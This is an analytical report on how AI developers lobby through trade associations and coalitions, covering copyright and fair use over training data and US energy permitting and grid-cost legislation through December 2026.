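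A company's presence on one of these lists is much better evidence, because it usually shows that the company helped fund the group. Microsoft's list also shows how much of its dues paid for lobbying or political work, which companies cannot deduct from their taxes. That portion was $283,500 at the US Chamber of Commerce, out of total dues between $500,000 and $999,999, and $67,500 at the Data Center Coalition. Across all the associations on the list, it was about $650,000, roughly a third of what Microsoft reported for its own lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 alone. That sum excludes BSA, and other members' dues pay for the same campaigns, but it still suggests that Microsoft gets more from its associations' contacts and reputation than from their lobbying budgets.

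Membership does not show that a company agrees with an association on any particular issue. Microsoft calls it "unrealistic" to expect any group's agenda to match its own in every area. Google's *Transparency* states that the company's support for a group is not an endorsement of the group's whole agenda, and Amazon and Meta make similar statements. These disclaimers are accurate, but they let a company benefit from an association's lobbying while disowning the parts that embarrass it. A company that keeps renewing its membership has at least decided to tolerate the association's positions.

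Google forbids trade associations from spending its dues on political campaigns, and since 2010 Microsoft has barred them from using its money for campaign advertising. These rules have limited effect because an association can pay for advertising with other members' money. Amazon gave $50,000 directly to TechNet's political committee in California in 2025.

### Energy companies, unions, investors and free-market groups

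The AI Infrastructure Coalition is the clearest standing alliance between frontier developers and the energy industry. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) lists 15 members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil and five electricity companies: Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West. Its co-chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican representative from Louisiana. Sinema has become personally involved in data center disputes. E&E News' *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* reports that the projects' high-profile advocates have irritated some of the local politicians who must approve the projects.

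Amazon also pays electricity groups directly. Its 2025 list includes the Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, and the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, whose members include the state officials who set electricity rates. A payment of $10,000 or more supports an organization that brings these officials together, but it does not show that Amazon influenced any of them.

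Utilities that want to sell more power have good reason to support new data centers, but they are less reliable allies when a state commission decides who pays for the new wires. The utility AEP Ohio joined consumer advocates in supporting a plan that made data centers pay more of the cost upfront, according to Hendrix. The Data Center Coalition and companies such as Amazon and Google opposed the plan unsuccessfully.

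The Hamm Institute for American Energy at Oklahoma State University and the lobbying firm CGCN Group lead the American Energy + AI Initiative, which comes mainly from the energy side. Bravender (2025), in *Energy alliance huddles with Trump officials on powering AI*, reported that the initiative met Energy Secretary Chris Wright and a senior Interior Department official in November 2025 to discuss how to power AI. Bravender does not name a frontier developer as a participant, so although the initiative's work may help AI companies, it is not evidence that any of them asked for it.

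There is less evidence of alliances with building trades unions. Data center construction employs electricians, pipefitters and other union members, and the AI Infrastructure Coalition emphasizes jobs, but none of its 15 founding members is a union. WLEN's *Coalition Launches to Guide Data Center Development in Michigan* reports that labor groups joined utilities and business organizations in a coalition called Michigan for Responsible Data Centers, but it does not mention any AI developer among the members.

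Investors can connect competing companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition. The firm has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, according to the Revolving Door Project. With more than 142 AI companies in its portfolio, it also has reason to oppose rules that large developers could afford to follow but startups could not.

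Business groups sometimes defend developers that are not known to be members. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Data Center Core Messages* (2026) gives local advocates a script admitting that the industry "has not always gotten it right". As proof of improvement, it cites a pledge by seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to pay for the power and grid equipment they need, and a separate pledge by Anthropic. Build American AI, an advocacy group, has adopted a similar message. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group endorsed Texas governor Greg Abbott's approach of making companies pay for what they consume, even though he had also paused new grid approvals.

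Free-market groups share the industry's dislike of regulation, and many also have ties to AI developers. Amazon, Google and Meta all list the Abundance Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the groups they support, although Meta may only have supported events held by some of the groups on its list. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes the Abundance Institute and Americans for Tax Reform. But it also includes Americans for Prosperity, which none of the three companies lists, so a group did not need their money to support the framework. The companies also fund groups that often criticize them. Google lists the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Knowledge, and Amazon lists the Consumer Federation of America.

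### When companies and their associations disagree

Developers rarely leave an association publicly. In one case before the current AI boom, Microsoft and Uber withdrew their support from the Internet Association, which Google and other large platforms funded. The association closed shortly afterward, at the end of 2021.

More often a company stays in an association and takes its own position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* from 2025 includes TechNet, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, oil producers and meat processors. It does not name the measure they supported, but its mix of broadband builders, AI investors and Trump administration officials fits the budget provision that would have paused state AI laws. If that was the measure, TechNet supported a pause that its member Anthropic publicly opposed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against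 the pause in a New York Times essay in June 2025.

Developers in the same associations often act separately, as the two Senate lists also show. Google appears only on the first, Microsoft only on the Cruz list, and Meta on both. OpenAI and Anthropic appear on neither, although TechNet is on both. A company may be absent because it objected or because the committee never asked it. In July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington to keep open AI models accessible, while Amazon and Anthropic did not, according to Enterprise DNA's *58 Companies Back Open AI Models* (2026).

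A company may fund groups on opposing sides. Amazon funds the Chamber of Progress, which has campaigned to defend AI training on copyrighted works, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios that own such works. Amazon trains AI models and makes films, so it has an interest in both sides.

In a major negotiation over grid connections in Indiana, Amazon and Google each filed their own testimony, and their association, the Data Center Coalition, brought separate experts. Ben Inskeep, who took part for a consumer group, told Hendrix that the members' interests were "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing".

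Microsoft has shown how a company could make such differences public. Its *Public policy engagement* describes a comparison of the company's climate goals with the positions of eight associations on 11 climate policies. A similar comparison for AI would show whether Microsoft shares BSA's view of preemption, since being a member of BSA doesn't establish that it does.

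## Copyright and training data

Frontier developers disagree about chip exports and state AI laws, but most of them take the same side on copyright. AI Progress (2025) told the White House that training on copyrighted works must count as fair use. The nonprofit's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's 2026 lobbying reports do not list copyright, so a reader who relied on them alone would not learn that the company had belonged to this coalition.

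### Why developers want training to count as fair use

A developer training a language model copies vast amounts of text, first to collect and store it and again while feeding it through the model. Copyright gives owners the exclusive right to make copies, and it covers almost anything a person writes, including forum posts and product reviews. Without a defense, a developer could owe up to $150,000 for each registered work it willfully infringed. Getting permission first would be slow and often impossible. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that always requiring licenses would put most works out of reach because nobody actively manages or licenses them.

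Fair use would solve both problems. Developers rely mainly on the first of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the copying. Courts favor a "transformative" use, which puts a work to a new purpose. Developers argue that a novelist writes to entertain readers, while a developer copies the novel to extract patterns of language that let a model translate an email or correct grammar. Two federal judges in California accepted this argument in June 2025, in cases that authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative. Earning money from the copying counts against a developer, but less so when the use is highly transformative.

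Judges seldom decide a case on the nature of the work, but this factor hurts developers who train on fiction, because novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing.

The amount copied appears to count against developers, because they copy whole works. In response, they cite the 2015 appeals ruling on Google Books, which allowed Google to scan millions of books without permission, partly because users could see only short snippets. By that reasoning, what matters most is how much of a work reaches the public. Developers and copyright holders dispute how much AI models reproduce. Meta has argued in court that nobody can get its Llama model to produce more than 1 percent of any work, while music publishers allege that Anthropic's models gave users identical or nearly identical copies of their works.

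The most contested fair use factor is the effect on the market for the original. Both sides accept that a model that reproduces a book word for word could reduce its author's sales. They disagree about whether the factor also covers market dilution, in which a model generates, for example, a thousand romance novels that compete with the book for readers but copy none of its sentences. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had barely raised this argument. But he also wrote that developers would generally need to pay copyright owners, because their models could flood the market with competing works.

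### What developers asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, argued from competition with China. Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever American law said, Lehane wrote, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He made four requests:

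- Discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies.
- Assess how much data American developers can get, and whether other countries are restricting it.
- Open up more government data.
- Monitor lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk".

A duty to pay for data would raise American developers' costs, but OpenAI's argument about China included no estimate of how much that would slow them down. The argument could also justify an exemption from any law that Chinese companies can ignore. Lehane used it that way in the same document when he asked for relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. He cited California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

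Google's reply to the same White House request (2025) sought the same result for different reasons. Google argued that fair use and similar exceptions let AI systems learn from scientific papers and spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations with data owners. It did not mention China in its short passage on copyright, but did in its passage on patents, where it warned that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could block American AI companies.

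AI Progress asked for more than either company did. It wanted policymakers to affirm that training is fair use, reject any new statutory licensing system and prohibit governments from compelling companies to provide access to source code, algorithms and datasets. The coalition mainly objected to bills that would make developers disclose their training data. Read literally, though, the last request would also rule out a safety law that let outside auditors inspect a developer's code. The submission does not show which members wanted that request, or whether any considered its effect on audits.

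### The White House framework and the Justice Department filing

President Trump sided with developers in July 2025. Launching the AI Action Plan, which did not address copyright, he said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book a model had learned from. The administration put its view in writing eight months later in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recommendations to Congress that also covered preemption of state AI laws. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as the first official publication of the administration's view that training on copyrighted material is lawful.

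The framework acknowledged that others disagreed, said the courts should resolve the question, and asked Congress to do nothing that would affect their decision. It said Congress could consider letting copyright owners negotiate jointly with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but that such a law should not determine when a developer needs a license.

On September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urging a New York court how to rule in the case that the New York Times, other publishers and book authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Federal law lets the department file such statements in any pending case, and the judge is free to disagree. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), this was apparently the government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over AI training.

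The department mainly argued that training should be judged separately from everything a model does afterward. It said that training alone shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a newspaper article in the market, and that if a model later reproduces an article, the court can deal with that output on its own. The department also rejected Chhabria's theory of market dilution, arguing that copyright protects an author's expression but does not protect a whole genre from competition.

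It also argued on policy grounds that licensing fees would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property, which is close to Lehane's 2025 argument. It further argued that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and that the money would go disproportionately to "legacy media outlets".

Two details weaken the filing. The department quoted the framework as stating that training does not violate copyright law, but left out the words "the Administration believes" and the acknowledgment of opposing arguments. It also told the judge that rewriting copyright principles for a new technology was a matter for elected representatives, although the White House had asked Congress to leave the question to judges. If Congress and the court both did as the administration asked, developers would keep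 fair use without either of them reconsidering it.

### The Copyright Office's different answer

The Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress that advises Congress, had reached a more qualified view in May 2025 after reviewing more than 10,000 comments. It declined to predict the outcome of any particular case. The table compares its report with the Justice Department's filing.

| Question | Copyright Office, 2025 | Justice Department, 2026 |
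| --- | --- | --- |
| What should a court judge? | Training together with how the developer will use the model | Training alone |
| Is training transformative? | Often, but by degrees; for a music generator trained on recordings, modestly at best | Exceedingly |
| Is it like human learning? | No, because people keep imperfect memories and may not copy a whole library to study | Yes; Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn from them |
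| Can competing works that copy nothing count as market harm? | Yes | No |
| Do lost licensing fees count? | Yes, where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop | The filing treats fees mainly as a threat to competition |
| Does it matter if the copies were pirated? | Yes | Left aside as a separate stage |

Both agencies relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision. The Copyright Office read it as requiring courts to consider the ultimate goal of the copying, while the department read it as requiring a separate analysis of each use. The department had the stronger precedent on market dilution. The Office called the subject "uncharted territory", and Chhabria acknowledged that no case had been decided on that theory.

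But the department applied its separation of training from outputs inconsistently. It argued that harm from a model's outputs was irrelevant to whether training was fair, yet it counted the benefits of outputs, such as the stories, songs and scripts that people write with AI, in favor of training. If a court excludes the harm for that reason, it should exclude those benefits too.

The two agencies were closer on what the government should do. The Office saw significant disadvantages in compulsory licensing, under which the law sets the price and owners cannot refuse. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now and asked the Justice Department for clearer antitrust guidance on collective licensing. The White House's proposal on joint negotiation would address the antitrust concern.

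The report came out in an unusual "pre-publication" version on May 9, 2025. Less than 24 hours later, the administration dismissed the head of the Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. It had also fired her superior, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, according to HHR Art Law (2025). The timing led many people to suspect that Perlmutter was fired because of the report, but it does not prove this on its own.

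Perlmutter sued, and an appeals court let her stay in office during the case. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order, so she could still issue a final version. In a footnote to its September filing, the Justice Department called her reasoning "threadbare" and told the judge not to defer to it.

### Copyright owners and their bills

Publishers and authors dispute the claim that models learn only facts and patterns. The Association of American Publishers told the Copyright Office that training extracts an author's exact choice and order of words. The Authors Guild said that developers seek out published books because they want models to imitate good writing. Screenwriters fear having to compete with scripts from models trained on their own work. The National Music Publishers' Association argued that a developer who copies songs to make new songs has the same purpose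 as the songwriter. This objection is stronger against a music generator than against a general chatbot.

Copyright owners also dispute that licensing is impractical. OpenAI agreed in 2023 to license part of the Associated Press archive. The image company Shutterstock earned $104 million that year from licensing to AI developers, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI deals. In October 2025 the News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents news publishers, told the White House that copyright was no barrier to AI development and gave the United States an advantage over countries with weaker protection.

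These deals show that developers can license large, well-organized catalogs, but they are little evidence that developers can license blog posts or out-of-print books, whose owners may be hard to find. The Copyright Office drew the same distinction, concluding that the market factor in fair use should count against developers where they could have bought a suitable license, but might favor them where no workable market could exist.

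Copyright owners want different remedies. The Authors Guild proposed extended collective licensing, in which an organization licenses a whole class of works unless an owner opts out. Record companies opposed it for sound recordings because they could already license those themselves. A company with a large catalog can negotiate directly with OpenAI, but most individual authors cannot.

Copyright owners have allies in both parties in Congress. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, lists the sponsors of the TRAIN Act as Democrats Peter Welch and Adam Schiff and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026. The bill would let owners subpoena training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. If the developer refused, a court could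 presume that it had used the work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorsed the bill.

The CLEAR Act, from Schiff and Republican John Curtis, would require developers to give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works used to train a model before releasing it. Neither bill would decide whether training is fair use. Both would make it easier for copyright owners to sue by helping them find out whether their work was used.

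Blackburn's draft "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act" of March 2026 goes further. Giella reports that the draft, the COPIED Act, and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would all make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material, and that the last would also cover personal data. The law firm Alston & Bird found that Blackburn's draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, declined to endorse the White House framework.

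Congress has enacted none of these bills. Copyright could still complicate a deal on preemption, because senators who want to protect musicians and authors may demand copyright provisions in return for their votes.

### Opponents of licensing who do not train models

Some of the strongest supporters of fair use have no commercial stake in AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, filed a brief in the OpenAI case in October 2026. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, explained that a ruling would affect people whom neither side represents, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. In 2014, an appeals court relied on fair use when it let university libraries digitize books for text searches and for readers with print disabilities. A ruling that narrowed fair use to hold OpenAI liable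 could make such projects riskier.

Authors Alliance (2025), which speaks for authors who support broad fair use, wanted Congress to explicitly recognize AI training as fair use to avoid long litigation. That would give developers more certainty than the White House's plan to wait for the courts.

EFF has also worked directly with the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Amazon and Google both fund. In August 2026 the two organizations filed the joint *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) in a San Francisco case about models from MosaicML. The brief is not evidence that the companies shaped EFF's views, since EFF had already told the Copyright Office that developers could not feasibly get permission from every copyright owner. But it gives the companies' position support from a more independent source than another trade association.

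### The Anthropic settlement and the ROSS ruling

Fair use has not protected developers from every claim. Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement won final approval in July 2026. The settlement set no precedent on training, but it gave developers a strong reason to buy the books they use. The Justice Department's argument would not have helped Anthropic against the piracy claims, because it covers training and not how a developer obtained its copies.

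On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defense. ROSS had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival legal search tool. The Rio Times reports that the judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so OpenAI can argue that the ruling does not apply to it. The ruling poses the greatest risk to developers that train on a company's material to compete directly with that company.

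Copyright owners are still filing cases. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

### Britain and Australia

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessible work unless the owner had opted out. OpenAI objected that opt-outs would create the same barriers as in the European Union, which already allows owners to reserve their rights. Google (2025) told the government that it would accept a copyright exception with opt-outs if ministers also added one for commercial research. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the proposal. In a March 2026 report to Parliament, the government dropped the exception as its preferred option without choosing a replacement.

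Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining in August 2025. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October. Harfield reports that opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia was growing in November 2026, so the dispute continued after Rowland's decision.

American technology companies wanted looser rules in both countries and did not get them, partly because neither country has a broad fair use doctrine. Developers there needed legislators to change the law, while creative industries only had to stop the change. In the United States, developers can rely on fair use, and copyright owners need a new law to be sure of payment. The companies' better results at home are therefore weak evidence that they lobby better there.

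### Lobbying or prior agreement

The developers got much of what they asked for in March 2025, at least from the executive branch.

| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government support in court | OpenAI | Justice Department filing in September 2026 |
| Official statement that training is fair use | AI Progress | Stated as the administration's belief, with no change in the law |
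| No statutory licensing system | AI Progress | Congress enacted none, and the Copyright Office advised against acting yet |
| No forced disclosure of training data | AI Progress | No federal requirement, though California requires published summaries |
| Resistance to foreign copyright rules | OpenAI | Britain and Australia did not adopt the exceptions |

The first row is the best evidence that lobbying worked. OpenAI asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits, and 18 months later the government did so in OpenAI's own case and made a similar argument about foreign competitors. The department cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites as evidence of AI's scientific benefits.

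Other evidence suggests the administration needed little persuading. Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI in January 2025, before any of these submissions. The department also had motives beyond those in OpenAI's letter. Its filing repeatedly contrasts independent writers with the New York Times, which Trump had sued for defamation in 2025, and cites a writer's criticism of the newspaper's data center coverage.

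Anthropic's treatment is also hard to explain as a reward for good relations with the government. By September 2026 the company had spent months fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk. Yet the Justice Department adopted a legal position that benefits Anthropic as much as OpenAI, and praised Anthropic's work on protein design. A company in conflict with the government can still benefit when the government wants the whole industry to grow.

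The administration would therefore probably have supported fair use without the March 2025 submissions. Lobbying may have affected when it took a public position and which arguments it used, but the public record contains no drafts or meeting notes that would show this. Lobbying had less effect on the courts. Alsup and Chhabria ruled nine months before the White House published its framework, and the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS four weeks after the Justice Department filed in New York.

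## Energy permitting and grid connections

Developers mostly needed Congress to leave copyright law alone, but on energy they needed new laws and quicker decisions, because a company can finish a data center years before the power lines to serve it are ready. In *Can Big Tech save the permitting talks?*, Brugger (2026) quotes Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition calling the two timelines "just mismatched in this country".

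Congress responded with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The act speeds up federal approvals for all kinds of energy projects. It also makes data centers pay more for the grid, which developers had not asked for in 2025.

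### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In its July 2025 report *Build AI in America*, Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, and that training a single frontier model could by then take five gigawatts. The company asked the government to open federal land to data centers, shorten environmental reviews, help build power lines, get utilities to connect new sites faster, and speed up approval of geothermal, gas and nuclear plants.

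OpenAI made its main request in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, urging the country to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. It said the United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China had added 429. OpenAI also wanted to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centers and grid equipment, so it was seeking public money as well as faster construction. As in its copyright submission that March, its main argument was competition with China.

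### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. NEPA may not apply to a one-gigawatt campus on private land if the developer needs no federal permit, land or money. But the campus may need a federal permit to fill wetlands, and the gas pipeline or power line that supplies it may need several. MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the review process often takes five years or more.

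On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on data center permitting that covered much of what Anthropic had requested. It applied mainly to projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. It told agencies to offer federal land, look for types of projects they could exempt from full review, and consider loans, grants and tax incentives. Anthropic had published its report only two days earlier, so the report is very unlikely to have shaped the order, although the company may have made the same points to officials in private.

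The order also revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that had offered federal sites to AI developers. To use the sites, developers had to cover the cost of their power and plan to let the government's AI Safety Institute evaluate models there for national security risks. It was unusual for a developer's access to land to depend partly on model testing, and Trump's order dropped that condition.

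An executive order cannot change the deadlines Congress has set for lawsuits, so opponents could still challenge a permit years after an agency granted it. The 2026 act generally gives them 150 days. According to MPR News, it also tightens deadlines for agencies and excludes projects with only limited federal involvement from NEPA review. A developer whose campus needs one minor federal permit could benefit a great deal from that exclusion.

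The act also makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit that an agency has granted. Democrats wanted this protection because the administration had halted five offshore wind projects in December 2025, which led them to suspend the permitting talks. It also benefits data center developers, since a later administration could otherwise cancel the permit for a gas pipeline or transmission line that a campus depends on.

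Oregon's Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, tried to add an amendment banning data centers on public lands, but Republicans blocked votes on Merkley's amendments, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

### Power lines

The campus then needs enough capacity on transmission lines, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. Because states mostly control the routes, one state can hold up a line that mainly benefits its neighbors. Utilities also argue about how to divide the cost. DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*, reports that Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, considered the cost-sharing rules by far the most important part of the bill.

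The research firm Rhodium Group modeled the version of BAAJA that senators introduced in September. Its report, *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), projects that companies would build transmission lines between regions at nearly three times the average rate of the past decade or more. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) found that even environmental groups fighting the act considered its transmission reforms vital.

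Technology companies and nine utilities fought over who would build the new lines. Some utilities have a right of first refusal, which lets them build a line in their own territory before any competitor can bid on it. Large electricity customers tend to favor competitive bidding because it could lower the cost of lines they help pay for. Utilities earn a regulated profit on the lines they build, so they lose income when a competitor wins the bid.

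Utilities and their allies also say that bidding wastes time. American Transmission told federal regulators that the bidding requirement in a 2011 federal order adds 18 to 24 months to a project, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. The firm called the delay "a catastrophe in the race for AI dominance". Utilities were therefore using a version of AI developers' own argument about China to protect their business from competition.

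The technology companies appear to have won. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the four sponsors' November text, includes a section titled "Prohibition of right of first refusal". The sponsors revised the text later that month, so the law may differ in detail.

### Connecting the campus to the grid

A data center campus uses a lot of electricity, so the utility must study whether connecting it would overload lines or cause blackouts. These studies can take a long time, partly because developers ask several utilities about the same project but build it in only one place. Historically, states have overseen these connections and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has not.

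In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to start a rulemaking on connecting large electricity users to the grid. Wright argued that FERC's authority over interstate transmission extends to large users that connect directly to that system, according to Bradley's *Faster Interconnections for Large Loads Are Coming* (2026). His proposal set out 14 principles and covered customers above 20 megawatts. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' association, wanted a 100-megawatt threshold and insisted that states regulate these connections, according to ENR.

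Developers had reason to welcome a federal role, since one commission might set a deadline that dozens of state and local bodies would not. According to a June 2026 summary by the law firm White & Case (2026), the commission's aims included studies lasting 60 to 90 days, which would help developers, and mandatory contracts to keep data centers from passing costs to other customers.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change its rules for large loads. These operators run the high-voltage grid for many utilities at once. The commission also revisited its December 2025 order on PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and serves northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) covers both decisions. The December order had told PJM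 to create new kinds of grid service for "co-located" data centers, which are built next to a power plant and take electricity directly from it. These included cheaper service for customers that agree to draw less from the grid.

In October the commission rejected most of PJM's plan. Developers had persuaded Washington to take up grid connections, or at least benefited when it did. But a year after Wright's request, they still had no settled rules in the region where they had built the most. The permitting act will add to the commission's work, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, writes that the main question is which of its new tasks it will do first.

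### Who pays

Utilities usually recover the cost of new equipment from all their customers. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a transmission line for a data center that accounts for a tenth of the utility's transmission demand. If customers share the cost in proportion to use, the data center pays $10 million and the others pay $90 million for a line they may not have needed. The data center would pay the full amount only if regulators assigned the cost directly to it.

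The sums are large because data centers are growing fast. According to a Senate resolution in the Congressional Record (2026), data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or roughly 4 percent of American consumption. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) projects that they will cause 61 to 70 percent of the growth in demand from 2025 through 2035.

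On March 4, 2026, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies voluntarily promised to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. According to TechRadar, the seven original companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and the pledge gave little detail on what they would pay for. Anthropic made a separate pledge. Amazon and Google had earlier opposed AEP Ohio's plan to make data centers pay more of these costs upfront, so they apparently accepted the general principle but objected to binding terms written by a utility.

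Four approaches to the problem were competing by the autumn.

| Measure | Who applies it | Costs covered | Result by December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | The companies themselves | Power plants and grid upgrades | Hundreds of companies signed |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commissions, which would have to consider a standard but could reject it | Power plants, transmission and local lines | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
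| Senator Martin Heinrich's bill | FERC | Transmission | Not enacted separately |
| Permitting act | FERC, with further protections that states may adopt | Mainly transmission | Signed into law |

Google and Microsoft backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The bill originally applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. In July a House committee limited it to data centers, and the Data Center Coalition, which counts both companies as members, opposed the narrower bill. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) also objected to the narrowing. The objection is reasonable, because an aluminum smelter that needs a new power line can also raise its neighbors' bills. The House passed the narrower bill 417 to 3 in September.

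CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026) reports that Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, then blocked the bill in the Senate because it did not go far enough. Heinrich's own bill gave the job to federal regulators but covered fewer costs. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* judged the House bill more aggressive on cost recovery because it included power plants and local lines as well as transmission. However, the House bill only required states to consider the standard, so its wider scope might have had little effect in states that declined to adopt the standard.

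Heinrich was also one of the permitting act's four sponsors, and the act takes a similar approach. It requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). The study estimates that data centers would pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office described this as the cost over the next decade. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the study, and the consulting firm that produced it promotes changes to the grid, so the estimate comes from people who favor this kind of policy.

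An additional $35 billion is a small concession by the industry's standards, about 2 percent of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that the newsletter AIStockWire counted, and data centers that have nothing to do with AI would pay part of it. Developers would pay far more if states also made them cover the cost of new power plants. Secretary Wright described that as settled, saying of new data centers, "You've got to develop power to supply it" (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). Goggin and colleagues describe a narrower federal requirement for transmission, plus a "Ratepayer Protection Floor" that states could choose to adopt.

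Analysts disagree about how much households will save. Kolus and colleagues project that the act's main provisions would cut the average household's electricity bill by $41 to $66 a year in 2035, though that includes savings from new power lines and cheaper gas. Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, told congressional staff that voters would get more data centers and little or no relief on their bills. The Rhodium estimates assume that the act stops utilities from shifting data centers' costs to other customers, but regulators have not yet written the rules to do this.

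Congress may also weaken the requirement almost immediately. On December 3, the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed a follow-up bill by unanimous consent. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's explanation that the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or other communications services. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the wording could cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but conceded that the effect was uncertain. If Earthjustice is right, much of the $35 billion could disappear. The House expected to vote on December 8 under a procedure requiring a two-thirds majority.

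Johnson, who writes a climate policy blog and opposes the change, attributes the bill to Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The sponsors originally planned it as a technical amendment to the act. There is no public record of an AI developer requesting the exemption, and telephone and cable companies would have had an obvious reason to request it.
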